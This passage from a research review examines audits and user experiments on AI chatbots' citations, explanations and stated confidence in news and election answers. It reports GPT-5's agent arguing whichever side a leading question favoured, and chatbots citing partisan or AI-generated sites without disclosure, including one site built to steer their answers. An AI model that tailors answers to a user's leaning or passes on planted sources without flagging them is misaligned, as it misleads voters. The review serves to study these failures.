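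GPT-5 was also the default judge, so an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's products, including the one that came top. On 100 test cases, its verdicts on whether a source supported a statement correlated with human verdicts at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. The audit is good evidence that citation problems were common in August 2025, but weaker evidence about which product to choose, especially now that the products have changed.

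The debate questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that GPT-5's agent argued whichever side the question leaned toward. A chatbot that lists only the reasons requested has arguably done what the user asked, but a person who asked the question only one way would have no sign that the opposite answer existed.

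Perplexity's ordinary search did worst on debate questions. More than 83% of its answers were one-sided, and over 90% sounded very confident. Fewer than 20% of the research agents' answers were both one-sided and very confident. The judge rated confidence by tone and never compared it with accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration.

### News and civic questions

One of the largest audits to use human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems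 in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

An earlier round by the BBC alone, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to 100 questions. The two rounds covered different countries and languages, so the drop doesn't prove that the chatbots improved. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they were partly judging how chatbots treat their own journalism.

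All of these audits can miss an answer that changes from day to day. Full Fact could catch such changes because it tested five models daily for ten weeks, using 22 questions (Disrupts, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, 2026). Fact-checkers scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

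In its first report, from 2026, Full Fact found that many chatbot answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and they attributed claims to sources inconsistently. One model abandoned a coherent answer.

An audit that asks each question only once can miss errors. If a chatbot answers the photo ID question correctly on 60 days out of 70, an auditor who asks once has an 86% chance of recording a correct answer. A voter who asks on one of the other ten days gets the wrong rule, and a citation or date in the answer may be her only way to notice the error.

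### Political sites that look like local newspapers

A citation can pass every check described so far even if its source is political campaign material. In the United States, political groups run websites that look like local newspapers, and the claims that chatbots take from these sites do appear on the cited pages.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit published in September 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

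The percentages for individual chatbots imply 24 answers each. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 answers and Grok in seven, a clear difference, but Copilot (13), Perplexity (13) and Claude (12) are too close to rank. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks also published far more during the period, so the gap may not reflect any bias in the chatbots.

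Readers could hardly have worked out the politics from the names. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet in Alaska, found that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. It also had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent.

NewsGuard sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that has shown its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. The ratings supply a form of stated authority that the chatbots leave out. Because it sells this extension, NewsGuard gains when people worry about chatbots' sources. Its analysts chose the twelve sites, so the rate for election questions in general is probably lower than 48.2%.

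The public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. About half of the responses (19) cited a network of sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, has published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT listed him first when NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a company can apparently do something about them.

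The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence their answers about the election. Werdmuller (2026) quotes the results in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%, the reverse of their order in NewsGuard's audit. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it also frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

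### When a supported claim hides an interest

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, explain that AI answers can fail to disclose a source's financial interest. In their example, a chatbot recommends a product based on a review by a paid affiliate. The review does recommend the product, so it fully supports the claim it is cited for. But the reader takes it for an independent opinion, and would probably give it less weight if she knew about the payment.

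An interest alone doesn't make a citation misleading. A manufacturer's own data sheet is a good source for the weight of a laptop, provided the answer makes clear where the figure came from. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask four yes-or-no questions about each source:

- Does it have a relationship with the subject of the question?
- Does the answer adopt its claim?
- Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
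- Does the answer adequately disclose the relationship?

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

omission = relationship × adoption × relevance × (1 − disclosure)

which equals 1 only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. If any of the four is unknown, the case stays unresolved.

Suppose a chatbot praises a Senate candidate's record, citing only The Alaska Navigator, and doesn't mention One Nation. This is an omission, because all the conditions hold. The Kalamazoo Beacon is harder to judge. NPR could not find out who runs it, and Zhou and colleagues don't accept a site's tone as proof of a relationship, so a strict auditor would probably have to leave the case unresolved. That is frustrating when every story on the site promotes one man, but it is better than treating a site as independent just because its owners have hidden their identities.

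Citation precision can't detect the problem because the rule's result doesn't depend on whether the page supports the claim. Zhou and colleagues have tested their software only on artificial records, which confirms that it applies the rule correctly. They don't estimate how often an interest goes undisclosed in real answers. The closest figure is from NewsGuard's audit, where 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site didn't mention its politics.

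### AI-generated pages among the sources

The Ballot Brief is also an example of a chatbot citing text that another AI system wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how common this is. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages, and the share was highest in answers about the environment.

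Most of the questions on politics and health came from records of what people asked AI search tools in spring 2025, which makes them more realistic than questions an auditor invents. The researchers kept only questions relevant to the United States. In the 16% figure, each page counts once, however often the chatbots cited it, and the figure depends on a detector that can make mistakes.

Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that not all AI-generated pages are bad. But a page may repeat something another model made up, and a citation to it would then support the claim even though nobody has evidence for it. Allaham and Diakopoulos also point to research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' software from reading them. Chatbots that can't read the best pages on a topic have to cite other pages instead.

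A shortage of credible coverage may also explain some citations of propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed study, found that chatbots could cite Kremlin-linked sites when credible outlets hadn't covered the subject, but it found little evidence that Russia had manipulated chatbots into doing so by flooding the web with these sites.

### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

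These audits don't show that people would find better sources without AI. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which four chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), AI answers mostly cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots also failed less often than the search results, which counted as failures when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

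Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI Overviews, using website credibility scores from 0 to 1. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results. But many people read only the first few links, and the top three results averaged slightly higher than the pages cited in overviews for the same searches (0.753 versus 0.736). Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the overviews' claims, so an overview can misreport a credible source.

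### Why the rates differ

These audits report failure rates from 11% to over 90%, in large part because they count different things. Xu and colleagues found 11% of claims unsupported. But only 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews they could check had support for every claim, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim. The 58% is the figure to compare with the broadcasters' 45%, because both count whole answers. Unsupported claims evidently cluster in the worse overviews, since if they were spread at random, an answer with 13 claims would have a 1 − 0.89¹³ = 78% chance of containing at least one.

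An audit's failure rate depends just as much on its criteria. In Forum AI's study, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but nearly 36% contained a factual error. At least 54% of the answers therefore failed only because the evaluators objected to their slant or sources.

Auditors also choose how hard the questions are. NewsGuard runs a separate monitor of false claims in the news, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots' failure rate rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. Some of the prompts imitate a user who already believes the falsehood or wants help spreading it. NewsGuard defends this in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* as a test of the situations where the stakes are highest. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses,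 but the failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary questions get false answers.

The same product can score very differently on the same measure in different audits. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90% in the benchmark by Du and colleagues and 58% in DeepTRACE, and Gemini's had 81% and 50%. OpenAI's agent scored almost the same in both. The questions, judges and product versions all differed, and nobody has repeated the tests changing only one of these. News reports tend to quote the worst result. For example, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found basic errors "at rates as high as 48 percent", which is the top of the range.

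An audit with a clear sample can show how often a product failed on certain questions in a certain month, and where the failures were concentrated. Repeating the audit in the same way can show whether the product is improving. An audit can't show how many people were misled, which also depends on how many asked, whether they believed the answer, and what they would have read instead. Novaknown cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 13% of American adults said they got news from chatbots, but NewsGuard didn't test whether any of them changed their minds or their votes.

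In an experiment by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount.

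## Experiments on how readers use sources and explanations

To study how readers respond to sources and explanations, researchers prepare answers, vary what comes with them, and record what people do.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the voter that her 18+ Student Oyster card counts as photo ID. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between scepticism (doubting the answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (taking the card to the polling station). The voter could doubt the answer and still use it because she is late. The researchers also separate trying to verify an answer from succeeding. For example, she could open GOV.UK and misread the list.

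Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies of people using AI systems, most of which involved AI errors. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Ten examined reliance alone. This is a problem because people can accept fewer wrong answers either by checking carefully or by becoming suspicious of every answer, which also makes them reject more right ones.

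Encouraging people to be sceptical of AI doesn't seem to achieve much on its own. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Cabrera, Perer and Hong had more success telling people where a system tends to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task.

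### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance.

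Software added these citations after the chatbot had answered. It searched Google for each answer and attached the top results, and no one checked that they supported it. Some participants instead got random links from other people's questions. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. Answers with random citations were therefore still trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

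Most of these readers couldn't have noticed a bad citation, because each citation was a bare numeral whose web address appeared only when they moved the mouse over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. Ding and colleagues count moving the mouse over a citation as checking it, so even the readers who checked may have read only the address.

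The checked answers don't seem to account for the whole 0.27-point drop. Trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only slightly below answers with no citations. Trust also didn't fall detectably in the answers that followed a check. Part of the drop may be chance, especially since the analysis treats 3,040 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten. That makes all the results look more certain than they are, including the benefit of citations.

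In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people representative of American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on public affairs, such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links again raised people's trust in the text, and also their willingness to share it. There was no penalty for invented or broken links, which raised both as much as valid ones did.

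The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, and it was larger among people without a college degree. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, but on average this didn't make them trust the invented references less.

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral measured whether people ended up believing something false, which requires questions with known answers.

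### Sources and explanations on hard questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave each of 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype chatbot. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

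The table's last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one is based on the assumption that people would treat a more accurate Theta the same way.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy | Their accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
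| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

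People also rated how well each answer was justified. When answers had an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51, so picking the answer that seemed better justified would not help readers find the right one.

Explanations look better in the final column because a reader who mostly agrees with a system that is mostly right will do well, whatever her reasons for agreeing. On these figures, explanations alone do better than sources alone once Theta is right more than about 75% of the time, but they are still worse at helping people catch the remaining errors.

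Even with sources and no explanation, people agreed with 68% of the wrong answers. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked a link, 24% if they had links but didn't click, and 20% if they had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. But even they usually ended up with the wrong answer, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, many people attempted verification and failed.

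A source gives readers material to check, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the links contradicted it. It also serves as a sign of credibility, whether or not readers open it. Some participants said that links made an answer more believable, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links.

These effects work against each other when the answer is wrong. For wrong answers without an explanation, sources raised people's accuracy from 22% to 32%, but they also raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. People were therefore more confident even though they were still wrong about two-thirds of the time. With good sources, the benefit of having material to check outweighed the harm of making a wrong answer look credible. An invented link gives readers no material to check but can still look credible, and Li and Aral's results suggest that this is enough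 to win trust.

Readers can occasionally use an explanation to check the answer it supports. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when people can use it to verify the answer. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may have affected the result.

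### Passages or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose only task was to check answers, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers could ignore the links. The researchers gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

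| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (approximate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (approximate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If 70% of the answers are right, the share of errors caught is

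c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The gaps between the three groups' accuracy scores were small enough to be due to chance, because people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the errors they missed. A company that measured only speed and accuracy might well choose the explanations, but anyone who needed to find the errors would prefer the passages, even though people using them rejected more right answers.

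Irons and colleagues gave the explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. They told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. The experiment therefore shows the danger of one-sided explanations, and giving reasons for and against each answer might do less harm. The researchers also excluded work by people who hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so the results don't measure how many people would bother to look.

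The harm was mainly in answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats to an animal. On these, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was too small to be conclusive. The groups were about equally accurate on simple facts. These results suggest that Ray's scheme of showing a quotation beside each claim would work best when a single passage is enough to check the claim, as it is for the Oyster card.

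People who saw explanations also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who saw the full article and 4.3 for those who saw passages. But they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages, so a survey that measured only trust in the explanations would have missed the effect.

### Evidence in the same window

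Readers open far more of the evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. It gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents in the same window with a click. About a third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

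One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The evidence showed that somebody had cut a quotation short. The original said that a badly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on a source for just 26% of the answers that had any. Having both documents nearby probably encouraged participants to open them, as did the task, since they had up to five minutes per claim and knew that they were fact-checking. A voter in a hurry has neither that much time nor instructions to check. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued sources but complained about the effort of checking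 them.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They were much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than Kim and colleagues' participants, but they also had an easier alternative, because choosing to "do more research" is less of a commitment than backing the opposite answer. Because everyone had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved these decisions.

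In Warren and colleagues' study, explanations made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong verdicts. This seems to conflict with Irons and colleagues' results, but their explanation group had no article to compare the explanation with. Warren and colleagues' participants could read both, and some said that a mismatch between the two had alerted them to a mistake. Explanations may be much less risky when readers can also see the evidence.

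Explanations still reduced checking. Without one, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Checking less saves time when the explanation is sound. But people who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so the people who most need to check its answers may be the least likely to do so.

### How far "merely helpful" holds up

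Kim and colleagues' results support the "merely helpful" position for real, relevant sources, which made people more accurate, although they still agreed with most of the wrong answers. But the position overstates the value of citations in general, because the invented references in Li and Aral's study increased people's trust without justifying it.

Whether explanations help depends on their purpose. An explanation can help a reader hold true beliefs by persuading her to accept a system that is usually right. But the one-sided explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment made errors harder to catch. So a developer can honestly report that explanations help while a fact-checker finds the opposite.

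Another option is to tell readers plainly when an answer has no supporting source. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then asked again with truthful notes attached to the answers. Depending on the question, the notes listed supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or identified missing aspects of the topic. A typical note on a worse answer described it as having "no traceable origin".

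People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and 165 of 300 with them. The improvement is large, but only 21 people took part, and six of them did all five sets of questions. People may also have guessed the expected choice when they saw the same pair again with a new note. In the other 135 comparisons with notes, some people preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical. Others dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, which seems fair for a question such as which Marvel film is best.

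The notes were also true, because the researchers knew how they had produced each answer. A chatbot would need to detect and flag its own unsupported answers. A false note that an answer was well sourced might mislead people as easily as these notes helped them.

### Who is speaking

There is less evidence about stated authority. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their documents and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants objected that it was hard to trust evidence of unknown origin, and some tried to guess the source from the format, language or use of statistics. At least one took the use of numbers as a sign that a source was respectable. The participants wanted to know where the evidence came from, but this doesn't show that knowing would have improved their decisions.

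Li and Aral presented identical text as either AI output or ordinary search results, and people trusted it less as AI output. This effect is fragile, because it was the only one of their main results whose statistical significance changed in a further test, and when topics were analyzed separately, it was significant only for inflation.

Experiments that label the source of advice also depend on participants believing the label. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), people learning to program were told that their feedback came from either an AI or a human teaching assistant. Of the 50 people told that it came from a human, 23 didn't believe it. An experiment that ignored this would underestimate the effect of a human adviser, because nearly half of that group thought the feedback came from a machine.

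Sounding like an expert is different from having an expert's credentials. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared advice written in AI, expert and peer styles, with and without labels. Without labels, people thought expert-style advice was less likely to mislead them than AI-style advice, but they rated its source as less knowledgeable. They were about equally willing to trust and rely on the two. Labels didn't clearly change any of these comparisons.

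Two experiments examine other parts of a speaker's standing. *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) varied whether the author of a medical post had the title "Dr." and whether the post linked to a scientific source. It measured how credible the posts seemed, not whether readers could tell good information from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers and asked participants whether false statements were more likely to be mistakes or deliberate deception. That distinction matters for stated authority, which can include evidence of competence, such as a title, or of motive, such as a funding statement.

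None of these experiments changes only the publisher's name, keeping the AI answer and its cited passage the same, and counts how many people decide correctly. Researchers could test this with the voter's question by showing people true and false claims about which Oyster cards count as ID. They could credit each claim to GOV.UK for half the participants and to a travel blog for the rest, then record who would turn up with the wrong card.

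## Experiments on how readers respond to stated confidence

A chatbot might tell the voter that it is 75% confident her travel card counts as ID. Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, it helps her only if she understands it and acts on it, such as by looking up the card before she leaves the house.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* reports eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151 people. All the participants were Americans who already used AI. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has a stake in how users react to such labels because it has its own chatbot.

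For interviews in March 2025, the researchers mocked up a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects and showed its confidence with each reply. In one version, the first reply had 85% beneath it and the second had 30%. All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

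These readings lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot lists ten documents that count as voter ID and adds "85% confident". On the first reading, there is an 85% chance that the whole list is right, while on the second, one or two of the documents are probably wrong. If the figure applies to each document separately and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked will see no reason to look anything up.

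Interviews with eight people, all between 16 and 29, can show that a misreading exists but not how common it is. The survey had no question about what people thought confidence meant, so we don't know how many users share the woman's view.

In the survey, conducted in May 2025, 947 of the 1,000 respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

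### Confidence labels on a screenshot

In the experiment, each person spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a badly wrong one, such as a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, source icons, or both.

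People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was just as small, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

The researchers had put high and low confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike, so people could not use the labels to judge correctness. If the labels had always matched correctness and people had reacted in the same way, the two effects together would have separated right answers from wrong ones by about 0.3 points, still a modest gap on a five-point scale.

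Most interviewees had preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people trusted percentages least, significantly less than "high" and "low" labels and source icons. This hardly counts against percentages, since people had no reason to trust any of these labels.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right, and the differences between the types of indicator vanished. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most after confident errors, which may be partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust, so it could fall further.

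*When Should I Trust This?* suggests that developers should lean towards cautious confidence figures. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but a system that states 70% confidence in answers that are right 85% of the time is also miscalibrated, and its users will spend time on needless checks.

The experiment also varied the subject of the answers to see whether people scrutinise some subjects more, which no study in Blanchard and colleagues' review had done. People rated the accuracy of answers about the drug at 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. But there was no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the subject was medicine. They were warier of all the medical answers, including the correct dose.

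All these ratings are first impressions of screenshots. Participants couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they had no decision to make. The ratings therefore can't show whether confidence helps readers decide how much research to do themselves, as one interviewee had said it would for him.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by some of the researchers who later invented Theta. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which they were free to check. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chosen them so that half were wrong.

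One group saw the answers without hedging. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their own accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy 67.9%, neither significantly different from the group without hedges. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording of a hedge matters, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so it is not clear that first-person hedges work better.

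A breakdown by whether the AI was right suggests that the two kinds of hedge worked differently:

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never with hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
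| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges made people doubt the hedged answers, but when a wrong answer had no hedge, these people did no better than those who never saw hedges. People who saw first-person hedges resisted more of the wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge, which suggests that reading "I'm not sure" had lowered their opinion of the whole system.

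Participants' comments fit this explanation. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed this to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. The breakdown was exploratory, so the explanation is only a hypothesis. If it is right, first-person hedges suit a system that is wrong half the time better than one that is nearly always right, where general distrust would do more harm than good.

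Placing hedges at random is a hard test of their value, because a real system should hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI had hedged every wrong answer and no right one, and people had reacted as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would have averaged (92.2% + 52.0%) ÷ 2, or about 72%, with first-person hedges and 71% with impersonal ones. People without the AI averaged 71% on the same basis. So even perfectly placed hedges would have done little more than cancel the harm from the wrong answers, although people might pay more attention to hedges that proved reliable.

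The experiment also gives reason to doubt what people say about checking sources. Across the groups with AI answers, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading link titles as reading the sources. The survey of 1,000 users relied entirely on this kind of self-report.

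Small changes of wording can also matter. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on an answer or look it up, going by phrases such as these:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
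| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had about 25 judgments, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect the answers of only four people. The gap between phrases of doubt and phrases of assurance is far too large to come from so few people. A developer who wants "pretty sure" to convey a particular probability would have to define it, as ODNI defines "likely" and "very likely" for its analysts.

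### What models know and what readers think they know

The wording of an answer may also fail to convey how confident the model is in it. A language model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but users normally don't see that probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. They use "calibration gap" for the difference in how closely the two match actual accuracy, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones.

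In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old models. The models' internal confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed hardly any of that information.

Readers also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right. The researchers had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 55% and 50% correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions.

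In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, so a long argument after "I am not sure" can offset some of the stated doubt. The longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

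Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, and in those, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations. The lead author's university announced that developers could train chatbots to give explanations like these (UC Irvine, 2025). That may be true, but no one in the study used such a chatbot. Readers who did might rely on its wording more over time, or stop noticing it.

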